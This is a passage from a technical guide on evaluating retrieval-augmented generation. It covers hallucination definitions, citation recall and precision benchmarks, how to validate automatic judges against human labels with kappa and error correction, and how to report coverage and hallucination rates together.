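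The main argument against calling G a hallucination is that most people take the word to mean something false. Voss's article, for instance, discusses hallucination rates alongside 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI. A reader told that a system hallucinates in 12% of its answers will probably assume those answers contain falsehoods. The strict definition can also penalize useful explanations, such as a note that Los Angeles is in California.

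Counting true additions as hallucinations still makes sense because a user who checks the table can't confirm the date or tell it apart from one the model made up. If true additions were allowed, the score would also depend on the judge's own knowledge. Many RAG products use private documents, and there may be no outside source to show whether an addition is true.

The case for counting G is stronger in grounded question answering, as long as the system was instructed to use only the supplied material. The evaluator can solve the problem with the name by calling the result "answers with unsupported content" wherever readers might misunderstand "hallucination".

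Some additions are too trivial to count. Jacovi and colleagues' stricter labeling prompt allows the judge to use world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". That could reasonably cover the fact that golf is a sport, but not the year a tournament began. California is a borderline case, so the evaluator should include a similar example in the prompt.

Keeping the labels for individual claims, instead of only the final 0 or 1, also lets the evaluator separate flagged answers that contradict the material from those that only add to it. A separate check with access to search can establish how many of the additions are true. An evaluator might report that 12% of answers had unsupported content, with 3% contradicting the table and 9% only adding details, most of them true. The separate check shouldn't change the hallucination score, or G would pass or fail depending on what the search happened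 to find.

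## Check the citations in an answer

Many RAG products have the model cite its sources, usually with a number or a link after each sentence. A citation check tests whether the cited passage supports that sentence. This is narrower than the hallucination metric, which tests whether a statement has support anywhere in the grounding.

The two checks can disagree. Suppose the model writes "The U.S. Open in Los Angeles is a golf event" and cites the New York row. If both rows count as sources, the sentence isn't a hallucination, but a user who follows the citation will find a tennis event. A correctly cited sentence can also fail to cover the gold answer. For example, "The U.S. Open in New York is a tennis event" is supported by the New York row it cites, but it is about the wrong city.

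### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two citation scores for a benchmark called ALCE. The models it tested are now outdated, but researchers still use the definitions. ALCE splits an answer into sentences, each of which can cite up to three passages of 100 words.

- *Citation recall* is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, support all of it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's score is the average over its sentences.
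- *Citation precision* is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's score is the average over its citations.

"Irrelevant" has an exact meaning here. Let *C* be the passages cited for sentence *s*, and let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if they support it and 0 if they don't. A citation *c* is irrelevant if:

φ({*c*}, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* ∖ {*c*}, *s*) = 1

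In other words, *c* alone can't support the sentence, and the other passages support it without *c*. If two passages each support the whole sentence, both score 1. Gao and colleagues allowed this because people often cite extra sources for important claims, such as medical advice.

We can make an example to score by hand by adding the passage "Wyndham Clark won the 2023 U.S. Open in Los Angeles" to the two table rows. The model then gives a three-sentence answer.

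| Sentence | Sources cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The U.S. Open in Los Angeles is a golf event." | New York row, Los Angeles row | 1 | 0, 1 |
| "Wyndham Clark won the Los Angeles golf event in 2023." | Los Angeles row, passage | 1 | 1, 1 |
| "The Los Angeles golf event began in 1895." | Los Angeles row | 0 | 0 |

The New York row adds no support for the first sentence, so that citation scores 0. The second sentence needs both of its sources, because the row doesn't name the winner and the passage doesn't mention golf. Nothing supports the date in the third sentence. Citation recall is 2 out of 3 sentences (67%), and citation precision is 3 out of 5 citations (60%).

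The precision rule can be too harsh on citations that give partial support. If the first sentence had also cited the passage about Clark, that citation would have scored 0, even though it confirms that Los Angeles hosted a U.S. Open. Human annotators in the same study could label a citation as partially supporting a sentence, and they gave it credit if the sentence as a whole was supported. This is one reason ALCE's entailment model matched human judgments less often on precision (77.6%) than on recall (85.1%).

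A system can also easily get high citation scores without answering well. Gao and colleagues showed that a system could score almost perfectly by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. The copied text covered little of the expected answer, so evaluations need a coverage score as well as citation scores.

Optimizing for the automatic score can inflate it too. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, this raised ChatGPT's automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%. Human ratings of the same systems rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, a little over half as much. A developer who uses a judge to choose between answers should therefore use a different judge, or people, to score the chosen answers.

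### Mark which passages are relevant

A passage can support a sentence and still be a poor source, for instance because it is out of date. To measure this, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to label every supplied passage in their benchmark, *GaRAGe*. It has 2,366 questions and 35,351 passages, or about 15 per question. Most passages come from the web, and the rest from collections that stand in for private documents, such as Enron emails and company filings.

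The annotators found that 31% of the passages answered the question, 26% gave related information, 8% were outdated and 27% were irrelevant. They labeled the rest "unknown". They then used the relevant passages to write a long answer with citations to each question. These answers average 192 words and cite five different sources. For 427 questions, the passages didn't contain enough information, so the annotators wrote a refusal.

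The labels allow a stricter hallucination check, in which only relevant passages count as support. The next table compares the strict and ordinary checks for five models from 2024. The first two columns give the share of answers in which every factual sentence had support. The last two compare the model's citations with those in the human-written answer.

| Model | Support from any passage | Support from relevant passages | Citation precision | Citation recall |
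|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1% | 67.8% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Nova Pro | 74.5% | 68.3% | 56.9% | 49.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Nova Micro | 48.8% | 39.9% | 48.2% | 75.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost 17 points under the stricter rule, because about one in six of its answers stayed within the supplied text but relied on a passage that a careful person would have ignored. Results also depended heavily on the share of passages that were relevant. When more than two-thirds were relevant, 77.1% of Gemini's answers addressed the question and were fully supported by relevant passages. The figure fell to 43.2% when fewer than a third were relevant.

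Precision and recall mean something different here than in ALCE. Precision is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the human answer, and recall is the share of the human answer's citations that the model also cites. A model can lose points on both by citing a different passage that contains the same fact. This probably happens often, because the average question has eight or nine passages that answer it or give related information, and the human answer cites only five.

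This overlap can't replace a check of each sentence, because a model can cite many of the right sources and still write things they don't contain. In the table, Nova Micro had the highest citation recall of all 11 models tested and tied for the best combined score (F1), but the passages fully supported fewer than half of its answers.

For the 427 questions without enough information, even the best model, GPT-4o, declined to answer only 31.1% of the time. When a model does answer one of these questions, its citations can look just like those in a good answer.

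### Read the full source

When a model searches the web or cites from memory, the evaluator has to find the sources before checking them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this case, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A user simulator asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

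The judge extracts individual claims along with their citations and searches for each source, in up to five rounds. It downloads web pages and PDFs in full, then selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words, and gives two verdicts:

- **Reference:** does the cited work exist, with the details that the model gave?
- **Content:** does the work support the claim?

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test. In one of the paper's examples, a model cites a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark and gives its details correctly, but claims that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error, and reading only the few lines shown in a search result might miss it too.

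The table gives the failure rates for research questions. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

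Web search nearly eliminated invented references but barely reduced GPT-5.2's misuse of real ones. Subtracting the first column from the last gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them. With search, this share fell from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5.

Part of Opus's advantage may come from easier sources. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT cited more research papers. Many of those papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have cited papers after seeing little more than the abstract.

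Averaged over all four subjects, web search cut the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2's rate for legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The averages also mix two kinds of measurement, because the programming test has no citations and counts whole responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command.

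These rates don't show how many claims are false, because a true claim fails if its cited source doesn't contain it. The content verdicts are also less certain than the reference verdicts. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with people on 97.0% of reference verdicts and 87.9% of content verdicts. If all its content errors were in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could be off by about 12 points.

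Across the three turns, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect citations in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies, probably because the model treats its own earlier text as reliable. In a dialogue, it is therefore worth counting an incorrect citation as a new error when it first appears and as a repetition after that.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the whole answer first and add citations afterward. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a search program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. On ASQA, these answers contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, close to the 40.4% for answers written from five supplied passages. But their citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for answers written from the supplied passages. Many sentences were correct but didn't resemble any passage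 the search had found.

Adding citations after writing an answer works much better when the model has written the answer from the passages. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B answered ALCE questions with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had a small add-on to the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model supply new ones. The new citations left more sentences without adequate support (recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%), but fewer citations were bad (precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%), and the combined score hardly changed. ChatGPT's poor result therefore seems to come mainly from answering without the passages, not from adding citations late.

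### Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can support a sentence that the model didn't derive from it. Someone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the sentence first and then look for a document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. In their terms, a citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if the document also helped cause the model to write the statement. (Elsewhere, "faithful" often just means that the source supports the text.)

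They tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents.
2. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of a document that the model hadn't cited for it.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.
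4. The researchers counted how often the model now cited the altered document for the same phrase.

A stray phrase added to the end of a document doesn't support anything, so a model that uses its sources properly should ignore it. When the phrase was added to a random document and appeared again in the answer, Command R+ cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

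This is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that it answered from memory. Most of the altered documents didn't support the statement, so an ordinary citation check would also have rejected many of these citations. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the added text may have changed how the model reached its answer. They tested only one model. The 57% figure applies to documents altered to attract citations, so it doesn't mean 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

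A more direct test is to edit the grounding, as in the "Polo" test for memorized answers. If the model still answers "Golf" and cites the edited row, the citation is probably post-rationalized.

A correct citation is useful to the reader even if the model answered from memory. Someone who opens the Los Angeles row and finds "Golf" can confirm the answer without knowing how the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more to people who don't open the source. A model that answers from memory and then finds a matching document looks reliable until the document changes, such as when a company updates its refund policy. High citation scores are therefore evidence that users can verify the answers, but not that the model read the sources before answering.

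### Find the type of failure

A single citation score combines errors that need different fixes. The America Open table can illustrate four common ones:

| Failure | Example | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists but doesn't contain the claim | "The golf event began in 1895", citing the Los Angeles row | Remove the claim or find a source for it |
| The statement is correct but has the wrong source | "The Los Angeles event is golf", citing the New York row | Change the citation |
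| One citation covers several claims | "The Los Angeles event is golf and began in 1895", citing the Los Angeles row | Split the sentence and cite each part |
| The source doesn't exist | Any claim that cites row 3 of a two-row table | Reject the citation automatically |

An evaluator can separate them in this order:

1. Use a program to confirm that every cited label matches a supplied passage or row. For web sources, open the link and compare the title, author and date.
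2. Split sentences that contain several claims, and give each claim all the citations from its sentence. Under ALCE's rule, the third example scores 0 on both recall and precision, although the row supports half of the sentence.
3. Have a judge compare each claim with its cited passages, read together.
4. Compare each claim that fails with all the grounding. If another passage supports it, the model chose the wrong source. If none does, the claim is also a hallucination.

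The evaluator should also look at which claims have citations. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model gave two citations for the word "novel" and three for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the answer, "three months". The average score for those citations could be excellent even though the user can't check the answer, so it helps to record separately whether the part that matches the gold answer has a supporting citation.

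## Test the automatic judge against human labels

The error rates Feng and colleagues report for coverage graders apply only to the prompts and answers they used. To measure a judge's error rates on other answers, an evaluator has to collect human labels for a sample of them and compare those labels with the judge's.

### Label a sample of answers

1. Draw answers from every system and from every combination of the judge's verdicts (covered or not, hallucinated or not). A purely random sample may contain very few hallucinations.
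2. Hide the judge's verdicts and the names of the systems.
3. Have two people label every answer independently, once for coverage and once for hallucination, with the same rules and reference material as the judge.
4. Measure how well the two people agree before they discuss anything. Then have a third person settle the disagreements.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the settled labels, in one table for coverage and another for hallucination.

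Human annotators need practice first. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave its annotators a pilot of 350 tasks and required 80% accuracy before the real labeling began.

Sampling answers by the judge's verdict makes rare outcomes easier to study, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers as hallucinations. People label all 100 flagged answers and a random 100 of the other 900. They confirm 80 of the flagged answers and find 5 hallucinations among the 100 unflagged ones. Each unflagged answer in the sample represents nine, so the judge missed about 45 hallucinations and caught 80 of about 125, or about 64%. Without weighting, the evaluator would get 80 of 85, or 94%. The true hallucination rate is about 12.5%, although the judge flagged only 10% of answers.

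The number of examples of the rarer outcome limits how precisely the sample can measure the judge's accuracy. If the sample has 50 hallucinated answers and the judge catches 80% of them, that 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 hallucinated answers, the margin is about 5.5 points.

### Tabulate the judge against people

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a legal study, gives an example of such a table. Models answered real questions about Korean fire-safety rules. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the National Fire Agency's official reply and returned 1 if the answer was correct and comprehensive enough, and 0 otherwise. To test the judge, two of the researchers independently rated answers that GPT-4o had written.

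| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Two rates summarize the table. *Sensitivity* is the share of answers accepted by people that the judge also accepts, here 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85. *Specificity* is the share of answers rejected by people that the judge also rejects, here 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968. For a yes-or-no judge, sensitivity equals 1 minus the strict error, and specificity equals 1 minus the lenient error.

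This judge rarely accepts a bad answer, but it rejects 15% of the good ones, which accounts for nearly all of its mistakes. Chae and colleagues found that these wrong rejections happened mostly when the official reply was short and the model gave more specific details. The set-up may be partly responsible, because the human graders could use the relevant legal documents to confirm details missing from the official reply, and the judge didn't have those documents.

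In a hallucination table, a score of 1 means the answer contains a hallucination, so sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags. The two tables can differ even for the same benchmark. In the image test from FACTS, Cheng and colleagues found that their coverage judge correctly identified 64.2% of the responses that covered the essential facts and 82.6% of those that didn't. Their contradiction judge correctly identified 78.3% of the responses with a contradiction and 82.3% of those without one.

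### Calculate Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. In the legal study, it is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* removes it:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge and the human raters kept their overall acceptance rates but assigned verdicts at random. For the legal study, *P*<sub>e</sub> = 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553, so κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between human raters is a better yardstick for κ than the common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The two raters in the legal study reached 0.88.

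Raw agreement is misleading when one outcome is rare. If 5 of 100 answers contain a hallucination, a judge that labels every answer "supported" matches the human labels on 95% of them, but its Cohen's kappa is 0 because that much agreement is expected by chance.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still accept almost every ungrounded one. When Jacovi and colleagues tested prompts for the first FACTS Grounding benchmark, GPT-4o with one template agreed with people on 83.7% of answers but accepted 98.4% of the ungrounded ones, and its kappa comes to about 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different template agreed with people less often (77.8%) but accepted only 21% of the ungrounded answers, and its kappa comes to about 0.40.

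Kappa falls as an outcome gets rarer, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 0.9, kappa is 0.80 when half the answers are hallucinated, but only 0.43 when 5% are. Kappas from datasets with different hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### How FACTS chose its judges

For the second version of FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues compared combinations of judge and prompt on 320 answers that people had labeled, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts and kappas in this table are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

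| Judge and prompt | Agreement with people | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 10 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.0% | 23 | 19 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 79.1% | 19 | 18 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.9% | 33 | 42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.6% | 46 | 69 | 0.32 |

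Cheng and colleagues chose two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with the new prompt. Accepting every answer would have given 78.8% agreement with the human labels, more than either judge achieved. Cheng and colleagues were right not to choose by agreement, because the combination of model and prompt with the highest agreement missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

They used *macro-F1* instead, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, giving the rarer class equal weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash won narrowly with 65.3, ahead of GPT-5 at 65.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt at 64.9. With only 68 ungrounded answers, a slightly different sample could have changed the choice.

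The prompt mattered as much as the model. With the new prompt, described as only slightly modified, GPT-5 caught more than twice as many ungrounded answers but wrongly rejected almost four times as many grounded ones. It accepted 88% of the answers under the old prompt and 64% of them under the new one.

On the labeled answers, the two chosen judges accepted 70.3% on average, while people accepted 78.8%. If the judges make similar mistakes on the FACTS leaderboard, its published grounding scores are several points too low.

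Gemini 2.5 Flash alone would have estimated that 23.4% of answers were ungrounded, close to the true 21.3%. But it missed 35 ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 42 grounded ones, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the total.

### When the averages match but the verdicts don't

The same thing happened with a newer judge, GPT-5.4, in a study of a university chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people and GPT-5.4 scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (support from the supplied policy text) and for correctness.

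| | Average from people | Average from judge | Judge–human kappa | Average kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, 39 answers | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Correctness, 43 answers | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

(These kappas are weighted, so a near miss such as 1 against 2 counts as partial agreement.)

The judge gave the same groundedness score as the people on only 28 of the 39 answers, although the average scores differ by less than 0.04. Comparing only the averages would therefore make the judge look much better than it is. The people agreed with each other far more closely (a kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.40 between the judge and the people), so vague scoring rules can't explain much of the judge's disagreement with them. A kappa from 39 answers is imprecise, but this difference is large.

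A judge like this could still give a usable average score for the chatbot, but it would be a poor tool for finding which answers to fix. The average would also stay accurate only while the judge's errors kept cancelling out.

The judge's errors didn't cancel equally for every system. Farinas and colleagues also scored a version of the same language model that ran at full numerical precision on a different service. The average human score for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while the judge's average rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48 over three runs. Anyone using this judge to choose between the two versions would have seen almost no difference.

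### Correct the rate for judge error

If the evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, a formula can correct the rate it reports. The observed rate has two parts, the good answers that the judge accepts and the bad answers that it accepts by mistake:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

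Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the legal study:

true = (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 0.72

This necessarily matches the 72.0% that people accepted, because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that nobody has labeled. In the main experiment, the judge accepted 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers when the model had the right legal documents and 44.0% when it had five retrieved ones. The corrected rates are about 68% and 50%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 18.

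The second correction is less certain because it holds only if the judge makes the same mistakes on answers written from retrieved documents, which may be vaguer or wrong in different ways. The judge's error rates have to be measured on similar answers, ideally from the same system on the same dataset. In the chatbot study, one judge was much less accurate when grading answers from one version of a model than from another.

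If the judge's error rates are wrong for the responses being scored, the corrected rate can even be impossible. The coverage judge for the FACTS image test has a sensitivity of 0.642, so a perfect system would score only 64.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7%, which the formula corrects to 107%. Either the labeled responses differed from those on the leaderboard or the sample was too small to estimate the error rates accurately. The formula can also give a negative rate, which happens when the observed rate is lower than 1 − specificity.

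The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Write *p* for the observed rate among *N* answers, π for the corrected rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, measured on *n*<sub>1</sub> good and *n*<sub>0</sub> bad answers. If the labeled sample is separate from the *N* answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

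[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + π² Se(1 − Se)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*n*<sub>0</sub>] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the legal judge had scored 1,000 answers, and its error rates came from 200 other answers labeled by humans, 144 good and 56 bad. The margin of error would be about 3 points for the observed 62.1% and about 6.5 points for the corrected 72%. Most of the increase would come from the small labeled sample.

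The denominator matters most for weak judges. It is 0.818 for the legal judge but only about 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of grounding, so the correction would triple any error in the observed rate. With a judge that weak, improving the prompt or labeling more answers makes more sense than relying on the formula.

False alarms distort the measured hallucination rate especially when the true rate is low. If a system hallucinates in 2% of its answers and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured rate is 6.6%, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers contain no hallucination.

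### Use published tests to shortlist judges

Published comparisons can help an evaluator decide which judges to try. The largest one here is *Judge's Verdict*, a benchmark by Han and colleagues that tested 54 language models on 1,994 answers from six datasets, including HotpotQA. Three people and each model scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with the gold answer. The benchmark can therefore help in choosing a judge for coverage, but not for hallucination.

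Han and colleagues first required each judge to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. A high correlation doesn't rule out a judge that is consistently too harsh. They give the hypothetical example of a judge that scores answers 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. So they also compared each judge's kappa with the agreement among people, which averaged 0.801. Of the judges tested, 27 passed both tests.

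Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Llama 3 70B reached a kappa of 0.811 and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806, while GPT-4o (0.728) and the chat version of GPT-5 (0.720) failed. But the line between passing and failing deserves little weight. The pass mark varies slightly between judges, so Qwen2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754.

In *GroUSE*, Muller, Loison and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 144 *unit tests*, small cases with a known right verdict, covering 16 types of test for each of nine questions. For a question about Pluto and Neptune, one test gives the judge a perfect answer, and another adds an irrelevant but supported fact about the tilt of Pluto's axis. The second answer should lose points for relevance but not for faithfulness. Other tests contain a wrong citation, a missing citation or a distorted fact. In some, the source is absurd,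 and the judge has to accept an answer that reports it accurately.

The table shows the share of tests that each judge passed. Completeness means including all the relevant information in the documents, and faithfulness covers both support and citations, so these measures correspond only roughly to coverage and hallucination.

| Judge | All six metrics | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
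| People | 96.2% | 92.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 77.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on GPT-4's evaluations | 81.4% | 81.9% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2% | 63.9% | 73.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 52.8% | 41.7% | 38.2% |

These models are old, but they still show that choosing a judge by its overall score can lead to a poor judge of hallucination. Training on GPT-4's evaluations doubled the small Llama model's overall pass rate from 39.9%, but lowered its pass rate for faithfulness from 56.9% to 52.8%.

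Agreement with a stronger judge was also a weak guide to how well a judge did on the tests. The larger version of Prometheus 2 is Mixtral 8x7B trained specifically for evaluation. Its completeness rankings correlated more closely with GPT-4's than Mixtral's did (0.62 against 0.43), but it passed 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%.

Unit tests are useful for catching a bad prompt before anyone starts labeling. They can't supply the error rates for the correction formula, because their mix of easy and hard cases is artificial. An evaluator can write tests for the dataset at hand. These examples for the America Open question count both rows as support.

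| Answer | Change to the test item | Coverage | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not golf; it is tennis" | None | 0 | 1 |
| "Golf, held in New York" | None | 1 | 1 |
| "Golf", then three sentences that accurately restate the table | None | 1 | 0 |
| "Polo" | "Polo" replaces "Golf" in the Los Angeles row and the gold answer | 1 | 0 |
| "Golf" | "Polo" replaces "Golf" in the Los Angeles row and the gold answer | 0 | 1 |
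| "Golf, first held in 1895" | The gold answer adds "first held in 1895", but the rows don't | 1 | 1 |

### Check for known faults

**A judge may favor its own model family.** The judges in the first FACTS Grounding benchmark slightly favored their own responses, but newer evidence is less clear. In the chatbot study, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first of seven models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B also ranked it first and scored its answers higher than it did. Farinas and colleagues couldn't rule out favoritism, because GPT-5.4's lead was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

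The risk is greatest when the test compares models from the judge's own family with other models. In Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember their past actions, Qwen3-32B is both the judge and the model inside many of the systems. A bias toward its own style would affect those systems about equally, but it could distort their comparison with GPT-5.2. Zhao and colleagues checked the judge against people and four models from other developers. The most direct check is to use the human labels to calculate the judge's error rates for each system separately, because a biased judge will wrongly accept a larger share of the bad answers from its own family.

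An automatic judge may give an answer credit for its length. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges that compared two answers tended to prefer the longer one. This may not apply to yes-or-no verdicts, and the legal judge did the opposite, marking answers down for extra detail. To test for both faults, the evaluator can add accurate but unnecessary sentences from the grounding to some of the labeled answers and count how many verdicts change.

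A language model judge can give a different verdict on the same answer when it is run a second time. Farinas and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, but a model that runs on a company's servers may still vary a little. For the FACTS questions answered from memory, Cheng and colleagues averaged three grades for each answer. An evaluator can run the judge twice on the labeled sample and report the share of verdicts that changed. Averaging several runs reduces this random error, but it doesn't correct consistent errors, such as always rejecting detailed answers.

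**Letting the gold answer sway the hallucination verdict.** If the hallucination prompt includes the gold answer, as MixAlign's does, the judge could flag supported answers or accept unsupported ones. The evidence is indirect. Chae and colleagues concluded that their judge treated the official reply as an absolute standard, but they were testing correctness. Muller and colleagues included a reference answer in every prompt, even the one for faithfulness, and GPT-4 still passed 92% of the faithfulness tests. None of those tests has a reference answer with an unsupported detail, so they can't show whether GPT-4 would have accepted such a detail. An evaluator who wants to keep the gold answer in the prompt should run the judge on the labeled sample with and without it, then read every answer whose verdict changes.

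## Report the two rates together

Every answer now has two verdicts, one for coverage and one for hallucination, which place it in one of four cells. This table sorts the seven answers to the America Open question. The reference answer consists of both rows, and the hedge "Tennis or golf" scores 0 for coverage.

| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the gold answer | A: "Golf" | C: "Golf, held in New York"; G: "Golf, first held in 1895" |
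| Doesn't cover it | B: "Tennis"; D: "I cannot tell which event you mean"; E: "Tennis or golf" | F: "Not golf; it is tennis" |

Three of the seven answers cover the gold answer and three contain a hallucination, so both rates are 43%. Only A is a *clean answer*, one that covers the gold answer and adds nothing unsupported. A reader can't work out from the two rates alone that one in seven answers is clean.

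Two systems can have identical rates and still behave very differently. Both of these invented systems have 60% coverage and a 30% hallucination rate:

| Share of answers | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 30% |
| Covers and hallucinates | 0% | 30% |
| Hallucinates only | 30% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 40% |

P gives twice as many clean answers as Q. Q often gives the right answer but adds hallucinated details to half of its correct answers, which a developer might fix by asking for shorter replies. That fix wouldn't help P, whose hallucinations all occur in answers that miss the gold answer.

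### What the averages imply about the cells

The two averages do put limits on the cells. Let *g* be the share of clean answers, *b* the share that cover and hallucinate, *w* the share that only hallucinate, and *n* the share that do neither. Then:

- coverage = *g* + *b*
- hallucination = *b* + *w*
- *g* + *b* + *w* + *n* = 1

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives:

coverage + hallucination − 1 = *b* − *n*

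Since *n* can't be negative, *b* is at least coverage + hallucination − 1. When the two rates add up to less than 100%, the same equation shows that *n* is at least 1 − coverage − hallucination.

The two rates also limit the clean share, which is at least coverage − hallucination (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of coverage and 1 − hallucination. For P and Q, the range is 30% to 60%, with one system at each end. The range is narrow when either rate is close to 0% or 100%, and wide when both are near 50%.

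Sometimes the limits are enough to rank two systems. In *DCD*, Kovalskii, Belov and colleagues (2026) compared seven RAG systems on 600 synthetic questions about housing developments. Their judge gave separate yes-or-no verdicts for completeness and factual support. Completeness resembles coverage but uses no gold answer. They published the two averages separately.

Contextual RAG, which adds a short description to each passage before the search, gave complete answers to 91.7% of the questions and fully supported answers to 82.3%. DCD, which picks a subject area before it searches, gave complete answers to 88.5% and fully supported answers to 96.5%. The share of answers that passed both checks must therefore be between 74.0% and 82.3% for Contextual RAG and between 85.0% and 88.5% for DCD. DCD's lowest possible share is higher than Contextual RAG's highest, so DCD gave more answers that passed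 both checks on these questions.

### MixAlign's results

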